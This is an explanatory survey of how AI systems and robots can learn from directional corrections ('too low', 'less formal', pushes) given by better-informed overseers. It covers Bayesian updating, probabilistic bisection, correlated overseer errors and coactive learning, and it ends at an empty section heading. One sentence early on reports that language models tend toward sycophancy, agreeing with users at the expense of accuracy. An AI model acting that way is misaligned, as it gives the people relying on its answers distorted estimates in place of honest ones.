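# Learning from coarse directional corrections given by better-informed overseers

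## Corrections that give a direction but not a distance

A directional correction gives the direction of a change but not its size, such as "higher", "less formal" or "further left". People often correct AI systems this way, leaving the system to work out how much to change. For example, a hospital's AI assistant forecasts that the wards will need 100 beds on Tuesday, give or take 20, meaning there are about two chances in three that the true number lies between 80 and 120. The ward manager, who has seen admissions from this morning that the assistant hasn't, tells it the forecast is "too low".

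The manager here is the overseer, the person or AI system that gives the correction and knows something relevant that the learner doesn't. The assistant is the learner, and it has to work out a lot that her two words don't specify.

The assistant first has to decide how far to move. Taken literally, the manager's remark rules out only 100 and below, so 101 and 160 both fit, though a manager who bothers to interrupt may be hinting that the gap is big enough to matter. The assistant also has to decide what else the remark applies to. Perhaps only Tuesday is wrong, or perhaps the whole week is, because the assistant's method ignores flu season. Finally, it has to decide how much to trust her. She could have read the wrong sheet, and doing as she says isn't a safe default, since language models already tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy (researchers call this sycophancy). These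 decisions depend on each other. The less the assistant trusts the manager, the less it should move, and if her complaint is really about the method, correcting only Tuesday's number will leave most of the problem unfixed.

### Other kinds of feedback

The manager could have answered in other ways, and each would have left a different gap.

| Kind of feedback | What the manager might say or do | What the assistant still doesn't know |
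|---|---|---|
| Directional correction | "Too low." | How much too low |
| Comparison | "110 would be better than 100." | Whether 110 is any good, or 130 better still |
| Rating | "Bad", or 3 out of 10 | Whether to go up or down |
| Demonstration | She works out a forecast herself while the assistant records the steps | Which steps matter and which are habit |
| Exact correction | "Make it 118." | Why, and so what to do about Wednesday |
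| Critique | "You left out the weekend's flu patients." | How many beds those patients need |

When the learner's answer is a single number, say 100, the differences between kinds of feedback are exact. "Too low" means the true value is above 100. "110 would be better" means it is above 105, the midpoint, if "better" means closer. A rating of "bad" means it is far from 100 in either direction. The differences are less exact for a letter or a robot's path, because there are many attributes to change and a directional correction usually names one of them.

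Papers define corrections and critiques in slightly different ways. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a correction as a change that improves a stretch of behaviour, so the person has to supply the improved version. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) requires only a direction. In its robot experiments, a person can push or say "go left" without choosing how far, and the push only has to point towards some improvement. Critiques vary most in how much they specify. An example from *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4", gives the location of the error and an exact remedy, while a critique like "this is confusing" gives neither.

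A bare direction seems to be quite useful compared with a score. In *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024) sorted written feedback into directional and non-directional and had language models use it to improve answers over several rounds, on tasks from maximising mathematical functions to writing poems. The models did especially well with directional feedback. Similarly, someone climbing a hill in fog with only an altimeter has to try a step each way and check the reading, while someone who can feel the slope can just walk up it. *Feedback Descent* (2025) uses the same analogy for written comments in general, but concedes that comments are approximate and sometimes contradict each other, so the mathematical guarantees for real slopes don't carry over. A slope also has a steepness, which a correction like "less formal" lacks, so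 the learner has to get its step size, meaning how far it moves in response to one correction, from somewhere else.

### Why someone who knows more may still say little

The manager has better data but doesn't give the number because that takes time. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 141 papers on human feedback and includes ease, meaning the time and mental effort that feedback takes, among its seven measures of feedback quality. Demonstrations and descriptions are among the most demanding kinds of feedback. To correct a household robot in full, its owner has to imagine what it should have done and then show or describe it, whereas saying "not like that" takes a second. The time and effort matter most when only a specialist can judge the work.

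Some knowledge is also hard to put into words or numbers. Formality has no common unit, so an editor who wants a letter to be "less formal" couldn't state how much less, even with plenty of time.

People can often recognise an improvement that they could not produce. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare this to a sports coach, who usually can't perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help. Jin and colleagues base their method on the assumption that the user can tell whether a motion is the desired one, but can't demonstrate the ideal motion or write down what the robot should optimise. They add that choosing the size of a correction is hard, and gets harder as the robot improves. A clumsy push still helps when the robot is far from the target, but makes it overshoot when it is close.

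The overseer may not know the distance either. The manager may have seen 100 patients admitted by noon, which is enough to show that the forecast is too low but not what the final number will be. The assistant can get a useful answer by asking "by how much?" if she left the number out only because she was busy, but if she knows only the direction, she will have to guess.

### Bayes' rule and reward functions

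Before the manager speaks, the assistant has a prior, which is a probability for each possible bed number. Afterwards, it should use Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. It does this by multiplying each number's prior probability by the chance that the manager would have sent this message if that number were correct, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

*Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) gives a simple example. An asset is equally likely to be good or bad. A good asset rises in price 70 percent of the time, and a bad one 30 percent. If the price rises, the weight on "good" is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the weight on "bad" is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the probability that the asset is good is 0.35 / 0.50, or 70 percent. The same rule works when the evidence is an overseer's remark instead of a price rise. The learner then needs an idea of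 how often the overseer would make that remark when it is true and when it is false.

The correction "less formal" is about what somebody wants, rather than a fact such as bed numbers. Researchers usually represent wants with a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how much the overseer wants it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of a robot that has to get past a rug. Its reward function puts separate weights on staying off the rug, not getting the rug dirty and reaching the goal. The robot doesn't know the weights, so it starts with a prior over possible reward functions and updates it with Bayes' rule each time the person does something informative.

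To apply the rule, the robot needs the probability that a person with a given reward function would have given this feedback. Jeon and colleagues treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and mistakes become rare as β grows.

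Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that crossing the rug loses one point or earns one point, and the person prefers a path around the rug to an otherwise identical path across it. The robot should then be 73 percent sure that crossing is bad if β = 1, and 95 percent sure if β = 3. The difference comes entirely from the robot's assumption about the person, since the person made the same choice in both cases.

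This view of feedback also shows what each kind leaves out. In the rug example, both paths in the comparison end at the goal, so the robot learns nothing about whether the goal matters. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have taken, including paths that miss the goal, so it also rules out reward functions on which reaching the goal is bad. When the person physically pushes the robot's path into a new shape, the robot learns about the rug and the dirt but not the goal, because all the reshaped paths still end there. However, the robot has to guess which options the person was choosing between, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead it to the wrong reward function.

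Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how many reward functions remain consistent with each kind of feedback, on the idealised assumption that the person never prefers the worse option. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest set, since one demonstration implies many constraints, while a comparison, a correction or an emergency stop implies one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the set most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and then stops. Comparisons can overtake demonstrations because enough of them can rank all the paths, including the bad ones, whereas demonstrations show only the best. Corrections in this analysis are complete improved paths, so the ranking may not apply to a bare "go left". Even so, it's a reason not to dismiss feedback that gives little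 information each time, if there will be plenty of it.

### Over-reaction and under-reaction

To say that a learner changed too much, one needs a standard for the right amount. The usual standard is the benchmark update, which is the change that Bayes' rule prescribes given the learner's prior and the overseer's reliability (the probability that what the overseer says is correct). The comparison is then a simple ratio:

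ratio = observed update ÷ benchmark update

In the asset example, the benchmark update is 20 percentage points, from 50 to 70. Someone who moves to 80 has a ratio of 1.5 and has over-reacted. Someone who moves to 60 (a ratio of 0.5) or ignores the news and stays at 50 (a ratio of 0) has under-reacted. Moving down to 45 gives a negative ratio, which Ba and colleagues class separately as a reaction in the wrong direction. Their "overreaction ratio" is this ratio minus 1, so zero means a perfect response. When there are more than two possibilities, they apply it to the average of the beliefs.

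For a letter or a robot's path, the learner's response is often judged against the change the overseer wanted. If an editor wants formality to drop from 8 to 6 on a ten-point scale and the learner lowers it to 3, the learner has moved it two and a half times as far as the editor wanted. A learner can pass this test and fail the Bayesian one, or the reverse. If the hospital turns out to need 102 beds, for example, almost any sensible response to "too low" will overshoot, even if the assistant made no mistake in its reasoning.

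### The benchmark rests on assumptions

The benchmark update depends on how reliable the overseer is, so the conversation alone doesn't determine it. Suppose a learner is 80 percent confident in one of two answers, an overseer picks the other, and the learner's confidence drops to 50 percent. If the overseer is right 60 percent of the time, Bayes' rule puts the learner at about 73 percent, so it moved roughly four times as far as it should have. If the overseer is right 90 percent of the time, the learner should have dropped to about 31 percent, so it moved only about three fifths as far as it should have.

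Experimenters can get around this by stating the adviser's reliability. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked language models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then showed them an answer from a fictional second model along with its stated accuracy. They divided the observed change in confidence by the change Bayesian updating would produce. This benchmark assumes the models believe the stated accuracy. It also leaves out shared mistakes, which a learner might reasonably suspect because the prompt said the second model was trained on the same dataset. Some of what the measurement counts as error could therefore be disagreement about the adviser, though the measurement is still useful.

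How far a person should move also depends on what they assume might be true. Ba and colleagues extend their example to five equally likely kinds of asset, with chances of a price rise running from 30 to 70 percent in steps of ten. After one rise, the average of these chances should go from 50 to 54 percent. With only the two extreme kinds, it should go to 58. A person who moves to 56 has therefore under-reacted if there are two kinds and over-reacted if there are five. In their experiments, which used coloured balls drawn from bags, people generally under-reacted when there were two possible bags, and most over-reacted once there were three.

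The case closest to the ward manager's remark is an experiment in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024). In it, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and were asked which deck it came from. Almost everyone updated in the right direction, but people treated very weak evidence as if it were about twice as strong as it was, and they updated too little on strong evidence. The proposed explanation is that someone who knows the direction but is unsure of the strength will make a moderate update, which is too big for weak evidence and too small for strong evidence.

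In the card game that counts as an error, because the make-up of the decks was available to everyone. The assistant has no such information about how strong a signal "too low" is. When the strength is hidden, Bayes' rule gives a moderate update, which will look like an over-reaction or an under-reaction only to somebody who knows the true number of beds. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) shows formally that a person who follows Bayes' rule on one part of a signal can appear to over- or under-react relative to the whole signal.

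The problem also arises when the learner has information that the judge lacks. Augenblick and colleagues also studied sports betting, where they thought it dubious to call anyone's beliefs wrong because bettors might know about an injury that isn't in the data. Someone checking the bed forecast afterwards could similarly lack information that the assistant has, such as months of records on how often this particular manager turns out to be right.

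## How far a bare "higher" should move an estimate

The simplest case has one unknown number and an overseer who is always right. The hospital assistant's prior for Tuesday is a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 100 beds, with a standard deviation, or spread, of 20. The ward manager says "too low", and the assistant assumes she would have said this whether the forecast was one bed short or fifty.

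Her remark rules out every number below 100. It doesn't favour one number above 100 over another, so the upper half of the bell curve keeps its shape and each probability in it doubles. For a prior with mean m and standard deviation s, the average of that upper half is

new estimate = m + s√(2/π) ≈ m + 0.80s

The factor √(2/π) is the average distance between a bell-curve value and the centre, measured in standard deviations. The two halves of the curve are mirror images, so removing the lower half leaves the average squared distance from m at s². The new variance is s² minus the square of the shift, or s² − (2/π)s², which makes the new standard deviation about 0.60s. The assistant should therefore move its estimate from 100 beds to 116, with a standard deviation of 12.

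Before the manager spoke, the assistant expected its estimate to be off by 16 beds on average, in either direction. She said "higher," so it raises the estimate by 16 beds. For any symmetric prior, bell-shaped or not, the right response to a reliable "higher" is to raise the estimate by the average size of the error you expected.

If the manager says "still too low" when the assistant announces 116, the assistant again discards the part of the curve below its estimate, and the average of what remains is about 127. If she says "too high" instead, the number lies between 100 and 116, and the estimate falls to about 108. The steps get smaller (16 beds, then 11 or 8) because each reply leaves the assistant less uncertain, so it needs no separate rule to shrink them.

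### An overseer who is sometimes wrong

Now suppose the manager gets the direction wrong with probability e. After "too low", the assistant should put a weight of 1 − e on the upper half of the curve, whose average is 0.80s above m, and a weight of e on the lower half, whose average is 0.80s below it. The two partly cancel:

shift = (1 − 2e) × 0.80s

If she is wrong one time in five (e = 0.2), the estimate rises by 0.6 × 16 beds, to about 109.6. The spread only falls from 20 to 17.6, since the true number could still be above or below 100. At e = 0.5 her remark is no better than a coin toss, and the assistant should keep its original estimate. In practice the learner rarely knows e and has to estimate it from the overseer's record.

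### An overconfident learner moves too little

In both formulas, the size of the adjustment is proportional to s, the learner's own uncertainty. The same "too low" should raise a forecast by four beds if its spread is 5 and by 32 beds if its spread is 40. A learner that overestimates the accuracy of its forecasts will therefore adjust too little, even if it trusts the overseer completely and gets the arithmetic right.

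Language models seem to give ranges that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models to forecast 1,000 quantities from the news, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The models could search older articles, and gave ranges meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing the answer. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the answer 79.1 percent of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, did so 61.5 percent of the time. If we assume that the errors follow a bell curve, the first model's spread is about three quarters of what it should be and the second's about half, and their adjustments in response to "higher" would be too small by the same proportions. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, so the gap may be closing.

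How the learner arrives at its spread also matters. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked some small models rough-estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99 percent of the time contained it about 65 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer about equally often whether the researchers asked for 90, 95 or 99 percent ranges. On the same bell-curve assumption, a spread calculated from its 90 percent ranges would be a bit over half the right size, and one calculated from its 99 percent ranges only about a third, so it's hard to say what such a model's prior is.

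Asking the model the same question many times and measuring how much its answers vary looks like an even worse option. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million answers to estimation questions from 15 fairly small open models. For the typical model, about 91 percent of the variation in error came from a mistake shared by all its answers to a question. The scatter between answers made up the other 9 percent, so a spread based on scatter would be about 30 percent of the right size.

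The learner's past errors are a better guide to how far to move than the spread it reports. If the assistant's past forecasts missed by 21 beds on average, it should move by about 21 beds. Epstein and colleagues similarly measured how far the true answers fell outside their ranges on one set of questions, then widened the ranges on new questions to match, and got close to the promised coverage. This only works if the new cases resemble the old ones, so a record from the summer may not help much in flu season.

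The corrections can also help show whether a learner's steps are the right size. If the assistant's spread is right and the manager is reliable, her reply to 116 should be "too high" 57 percent of the time, because more of the remaining probability lies below 116 than above it. A learner that usually hears a second "higher" after the first is probably taking steps that are too small.

### Repeated corrections as a search

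When an overseer gives a series of corrections, each new estimate also tests whether the true value is higher or lower. If every number in a range is equally likely and the overseer is never wrong, the best approach is binary search, which means guessing the middle, discarding the half that the overseer's reply rules out, and repeating. Seven guesses are enough to find any whole number from 1 to 100.

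A language model won't necessarily do this. *GEM* (2025), a collection of training environments for language models, includes a game of guessing a number from 1 to 50. In one version of the training, each extra turn reduced the reward's value by only 0.1 percent. In the example game, the model guessed 14, was told "higher", and guessed 22, although the middle of the remaining range was between 32 and 33. It kept moving up in small steps until it had used all ten turns. When the reduction was 10 percent per turn, the model learned binary search, which never needs more than six guesses here. The first model followed the direction correctly, but its training gave it little reason to take bigger steps.

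A single wrong answer makes binary search discard the half that contains the true value. If the manager is wrong one time in five, she has only a 21 percent chance of getting seven answers in a row right. The obvious fix, which *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) uses as a baseline, is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. Asking each question three times lowers the error rate per question to about 10 percent, but that takes 21 answers and the whole search still succeeds less than half the time. Majority voting also discards information, because it treats a vote of three to nil the same as a vote of two to one.

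The probabilistic bisection algorithm never throws anything away. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012), in *Twenty Questions with Noise*, credit the idea to the information theorist Michael Horstein. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, set out the steps, for an overseer who is right with probability p:

1. Ask about the median of the current beliefs, the point with half the probability on each side.
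2. Multiply the probability of every number on the side the overseer favours by 2p, and of every number on the other side by 2(1 − p).
3. Find the new median and ask again.

The factors of 2 keep the total probability at 1, and the result is Bayes' rule. With p = 0.8, suppose the assistant asks about 100 and the manager says "too low". The assistant multiplies the probability of every number above 100 by 1.6 and of every number below by 0.4, which moves the median to about 109.8. If the manager then says 109.8 is too high, the median drops to 103.5. If she says it is too low, the median rises to 117. Numbers below 100 remain possible, so later answers can correct an early mistake.

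Asking about the median gets the most information from the next answer. Jedynak and colleagues proved that this greedy approach is also the best plan for the whole series of questions if the aim is to minimize the remaining uncertainty, measured by entropy.

Information theory also limits how fast any method can go. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, explain that the search has to get the answer through a noisy channel, as if the overseer were sending it over a bad phone line. The limit makes it possible to compare unreliable answers with perfect ones:

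| Chance that the overseer is wrong | Estimate after one "too low" | Answers needed to match one perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 116.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 112.8 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 109.6 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 106.4 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 103.2 | 34 |

As an overseer's error rate rises, the information in each answer falls much faster than the size of the step it justifies. If the overseer is wrong 40 percent of the time, the assistant should still take a fifth of the full step, but it needs 34 answers to learn as much as it would from one perfect answer. At an error rate of 20 percent, finding one number among 100 takes about 24 answers, plus some extra to be certain.

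If p stays the same throughout, probabilistic bisection is about as fast as one could hope. Waeber, Frazier and Henderson proved in 2013 that it converges at a geometric rate: the error shrinks by a roughly constant percentage with each answer, as in ordinary binary search. *Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence* derives the same rate by tracking the points asked about, which move back and forth across the truth as they approach it.

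However, a constant p is often unrealistic. If the true number is 118 beds, the manager can easily tell that 60 is too few, but she may be close to guessing when the forecast is 117. Frazier and colleagues deal with this by repeating each question until one answer has a clear enough lead, and only then updating. Questions need more repeats as the search gets closer to the truth. The error then shrinks slightly more slowly than one over the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes about four times as many answers.

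The older approach to such problems is stochastic approximation, whose best-known version is the Robbins-Monro procedure. The learner moves its estimate in the direction of each noisy signal, by steps that shrink on a set schedule. This is slightly faster than bisection when the overseer's accuracy fades near the truth, but someone has to choose the schedule, and a bad choice makes it slow. Bisection is faster when the signal stays strong right up to the truth. Yu, Banerjee and Ritov (2025), in *The Root Finding Problem Revisited*, show that the Robbins-Monro error then shrinks only in proportion to 1/n after n answers, while the error of their bisection method shrinks exponentially. So a manager can guide the assistant to the number much faster when she is comparing the forecast with a figure on her screen than when she is judging by feel.

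In the second case it may be better to settle for a number that is close enough. Karp and Kleinberg studied this version in 2007. In the hospital example, the aim is to find a forecast that the manager is equally likely to call "too high" or "too low", to within a margin ε. They proved that the number of answers needed grows in proportion to (log n)/ε², where n is the number of candidates. Doubling the range of possible bed numbers therefore adds a fixed number of questions, but halving the margin quadruples the total. Gretta and Price point out that Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms are slower than simple repetition at any realistic size, and give one that is faster than repetition from about a thousand candidates.

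All of this applies to estimating a single number. Frazier and colleagues left open whether probabilistic bisection can work in more than one dimension, and a letter or a robot's path can vary in many dimensions.

### When the overseer repeats the same mistake

These methods overcome errors by collecting more answers, which only helps if the errors are independent. Suppose two managers, each wrong one time in five, independently say that 100 is too low. The second answer raises the odds that 100 is too low from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and the estimate rises from 109.6 to about 114. If one manager says it twice because she looked at the same sheet twice, the estimate should stay at 109.6, and an assistant that counts her answers as independent will raise it too far.

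*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) studies a mild form of this problem. The task is to sort a list by comparing pairs of items, when some comparisons come out wrong and repeating a comparison always gives the same result. Even the best method will leave some items out of place by a distance that grows with the logarithm of the list's length. It can still find roughly where a new item belongs, because a wrong result against one item doesn't make the result against its neighbour wrong too. The assistant's equivalent would be to ask about 111 when it can't get a fresh answer about 110.

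That doesn't help if all of the manager's answers come from the same wrong sheet. If the sheet shows 118 beds, she will say "too low" to everything below 118 and "too high" to everything above, and an assistant using probabilistic bisection will quickly become almost certain of 118. But if a fifth of her answers were random mistakes, two dozen answers would almost certainly include some contradictions. If there are none, the assistant should conclude that she has one figure in mind and consider whether that figure is right. If there is a 20 percent chance that it belongs to another ward and has nothing to do with Tuesday, the best estimate is 0.8 × 118 + 0.2 × 100, or about 114, with a spread of 11 or 12 beds that no further questions to her will reduce.

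When the overseer is a language model, shared mistakes are probably the norm. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculate that thirty answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models to only about 1.65. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model removed 93 percent of their disagreement but did not change their shared error. Their models gave estimates rather than saying "higher" or "lower", but a model that thinks the answer is 90 will presumably say "lower" to an estimate of 100 however many times the learner asks.

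## Learning several preferences from the direction of corrections

A robot carrying a cup of coffee across a desk should be quick, keep the cup level and stay away from the laptop. These goals conflict, because a wide detour around the laptop takes longer. Like the robot that had to get past a rug, this one has a reward function with a weight on each feature of a path, such as its length and how close it comes to the laptop, and it takes the path with the highest total reward. When somebody corrects its path by pushing its arm away from the laptop, the robot should use the push to correct its weights too, so that it does better on the rest of this trip and on the next one.

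### Treating a push as information

Robots traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gave way, then went back to its planned path as soon as the person let go, so the person had to keep pushing. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence about the weights instead. Their robot responds in three steps:

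1. It estimates the path the person wanted by bending the rest of its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. A harder push makes a bigger bend.
2. It compares the features of the bent path with those of the planned path.
3. It updates the weights and plans a new path:

new weights = old weights + η × (features of bent path − features of planned path)

If the bent path stays further from the laptop, the weight on distance goes up. Bajcsy and colleagues derived this formula from Bayes' rule with several approximations, in which η is the variance of the robot's prior over the weights. A robot that is less sure of its weights therefore changes them more, just as the hospital assistant should move a more uncertain forecast further. But η stays the same after every push, while the assistant's steps got smaller as the manager's replies reduced its uncertainty.

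Ten people with technical backgrounds tried this on a robot arm that carried a cup but tilted it, held it too high or passed it over a laptop. They used much less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned than when it gave way and then returned to its old path. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the arm that didn't learn, though they found the two about equally predictable. The arm took only two features into account, its speed and the one that needed fixing. The results show that pushes are worth learning from, but are little help in judging whether the steps were the right size.

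### Why the size of a push causes trouble

A harder push bends the path further, so the person has to get the force about right. Suppose they want the cup to pass the laptop at 20 cm, and being too close is as bad as being too far. If the cup is at 10 cm, they can move it outwards by any distance under 20 cm and still leave it closer to the ideal than before. If it is at 19 cm, moving it outwards by more than 2 cm makes things worse. Jin and colleagues' main argument against corrections with a magnitude is that this acceptable range shrinks as the robot nears the ideal. By contrast, half of all directions remain acceptable however close the robot gets.

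They demonstrated the problem on a simulated pendulum, using an artificial overseer whose pushes were all the same size. With the largest pushes, the method that uses magnitude learned fastest at first, but its errors rose sharply after about 30 corrections. Pushes about a third smaller avoided this but made learning slow. A method that used only the direction found the right weights at every push size tested.

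This simulation is a slightly unfair test of learning from the size of a push. A real person might push more gently near the goal, and the learner could shrink its steps on a schedule, as the Robbins-Monro procedure does. So the overshoot may come more from the fixed steps than from using the size of the push.

### Cutting away weights

Jin and colleagues' own method ignores the size of the push. To see how it works, suppose the robot only has to choose the distance x between the cup and the laptop, in centimetres, and that the cost of a path (lower is better) is

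cost = s·x² + p·(30 − x)²

The weight s penalises detours and the weight p penalises getting close to the laptop. The cheapest distance is 30p/(s + p). The method repeats four steps:

1. The robot guesses the weights and takes the best path for that guess. With s = 1 and p = 1, it passes the laptop at 15 cm.
2. The person pushes the cup outwards. The method assumes that the push has a positive inner product with the direction in which the person's true cost falls fastest, meaning that the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart.
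3. The robot works out which weights would make this push an improvement. At 15 cm, moving outwards reduces the cost at a rate of 30(p − s), so p must be greater than s. The robot discards every pair of weights for which it isn't.
4. The robot picks its next guess from the middle of the weights that remain.

Because the cost is a weighted sum, the condition in step 3 is always a linear inequality. The weights that satisfy it form a half-space, whose boundary is a line when there are two weights and a plane when there are three. The boundary always runs through the current guess because the robot had already chosen the best path for that guess, so if the guess were right, no small push could have improved the path.

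If each weight can be anything from 0 to 2, the possible pairs form a square, and the first push cuts it in half along the diagonal. The robot's next guess is the centre of the largest ellipse that fits inside the remaining triangle. This is like guessing the middle of a range of bed numbers, but in several dimensions. The guess is s = 2/3 and p = 4/3, so the cup moves out to 20 cm. A second outward push would move it to 24 cm, and an inward push would bring it back to about 17 cm. The size of each step depends on which weights are still possible, so someone has to choose the initial range but not a step size.

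The robot guesses from the middle because a cut through a guess near the edge might remove only a sliver. With r weights and the centre of the largest ellipsoid, each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume. The number of corrections needed is then at most

K = r log(R/ε) / −log(1 − 1/r)

where R is the largest value a weight could have and ε is the accuracy required. Jin and colleagues' pendulum had four weights of up to 5 and an accuracy of 0.1, which gives 55 corrections. A two-jointed arm with five weights of up to 4 needed at most 83. The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. Guessing the centre of gravity instead would remove at least 37 percent each time, however many weights there are, but the centre of gravity is harder to compute.

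The guarantee limits only the volume of the remaining region, which can be small even when the region is long. With two weights and an accuracy of 0.1, the robot stops when the area falls to 0.04, which could be a strip 10 units long and 0.004 wide, leaving one combination of the weights almost unknown. Like ordinary binary search, the method also never recovers a discarded answer, so one push in the wrong direction can eliminate the true weights. To protect against this, the robot can average several pushes before it makes a cut. The pushes also have to serve a consistent goal, which they don't if the person steers the robot left around an obstacle on one attempt and right on the next.

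### The user study and the drone test

Jin and colleagues compared their method with the magnitude-based one in two simulated games. In one, a robot arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, a quadrotor drone had to fly through a gate and land. The 17 volunteers, all from Purdue's engineering college and new to the games, made corrections by pressing keys. With the magnitude-based method, holding a key longer made the correction bigger. Everyone played five rounds of each game with each method, in varying order and without knowing which method was in use. A round failed if the robot couldn't do the task after 20 corrections in the arm game or 15 in the drone game.

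| Average result | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: successful rounds | 98% | 80% |
| Arm: corrections per success | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Arm: failed rounds before steady success | 0 | 0.8 |
| Drone: successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Drone: corrections per success | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| Drone: failed rounds before steady success | 0 | 0.2 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the last. One participant's successful round shows how the steps shrink. Two presses of the left key moved the weight on the second joint's angle from 0 to −1.5 and then to −2.03. After one press of the down key, the arm cleared the obstacle.

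Jin and colleagues then tried the method on a real drone, a Parrot Mambo, with a newcomer who had practised on the simulated one. The drone first flew past the side of the gate, then came in too low. On its third attempt it got too close to a pillar and stopped itself, but the user had already pressed a key to correct it, and the method still used that correction. On the fourth attempt it flew through the gate and landed on the target. The test involved only one person, but the drone learned from three corrections.

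The study is good evidence that the whole system works better, but weaker evidence that ignoring the size of corrections is the reason, because the two methods also learn differently. The cutting method keeps every past correction as a constraint and jumps to the middle of the preferences still consistent with them, while the other method takes a small step after each correction. This difference alone could explain much of the gap between 4 corrections and 11. Holding down a key is also an awkward way to express force, and people might do better with their hands on a real robot arm.

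*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, including Jin, 2024) uses the same kind of cut to learn a safety limit that the robot must stay within. They assume that a range of weights would satisfy the user, instead of a single right answer. This lets the robot detect when it can't succeed. If the user is still correcting it after the maximum number of corrections, no weights on its list of features would satisfy the user, perhaps because the user cares about something that isn't on the list. In two simulated games and a water-pouring task with a real robot arm, users taught the robot its limit with tens of corrections.

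### Learning from slightly better options

The older approach, coactive learning, has the overseer supply a slightly better option instead of a direction. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, introduced it with examples such as web search. If a user skips the first result and clicks on the second and fourth, they would probably have preferred a ranking with those two at the top, though that may not be the best ranking possible. The learner starts with all its weights at zero, presents the option that scores highest under its current weights, receives a better one and updates:

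new weights = old weights + features of the better option − features of the presented option

This is the formula Bajcsy and colleagues later derived for pushes, with η = 1. Shivaswamy and Joachims justified it by limiting the learner's regret, which is how much worse its option is than the best one, by the user's own scoring. If each improvement closes at least a fraction α of that gap, then after T rounds

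average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R is the largest possible length of the feature list, treated as a vector, and ‖w*‖ is the length of the user's true weight vector. Four times as many rounds therefore halve the limit. The learner doesn't need to know α, but small improvements cost time. If users close a tenth of the gap instead of half, the limit is five times higher. When an improvement falls short of α, the average shortfall divided by α is added to the limit. No algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general.

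In the proof, the learner always presents the option that scores highest under its current weights, so the user's alternative never scores higher under those weights. This limits how much each update can lengthen the weight vector, and after T rounds its length is at most 2R√T. Each update also increases the inner product of the learned and true weights by exactly the size of that round's improvement. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the improvements sum to at most 2R√T‖w*‖. This bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average improvement has to shrink. The average regret is at most 1/α times the average improvement, so it has to shrink too.

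People seem able to supply slightly better options. Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from 16 students' Google searches and moved the results each student had clicked to the top. The new ranking was better in about 60 percent of cases, worse in about 10 percent, and unchanged in most of the rest. This held even when the experimenters had reversed the order of the original search results.

*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to a two-armed Baxter robot that moved groceries at a checkout. Users could pick a better path from a ranked list or take hold of the arm and move one point on its path. Five users needed, on average, about three choices from the list, two adjustments by hand and five and a half minutes per task. They relied more on moving the arm on harder tasks.

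Jain and colleagues also tested a version of the robot that treats each improved path as the ideal one. It scored 0.46 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 for coactive learning and 0.57 for a planner with hand-written rules. It did worse than the planner because it accumulated contradictory examples of the ideal path. Treating an improvement as the ideal can therefore lose most of the benefit of the feedback.

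Many other kinds of feedback fit the same framework. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) turns each correction into a penalty on the robot's options and uses a standard algorithm to keep the total penalty low. In the paper's simulated household, "avoid doors" gave a penalty of 0 to paths that kept further from doors than the robot's choice, and 100 to all others. The penalty also depends only on the direction of the change, not its size.

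### Why low regret doesn't mean the robot found the weights

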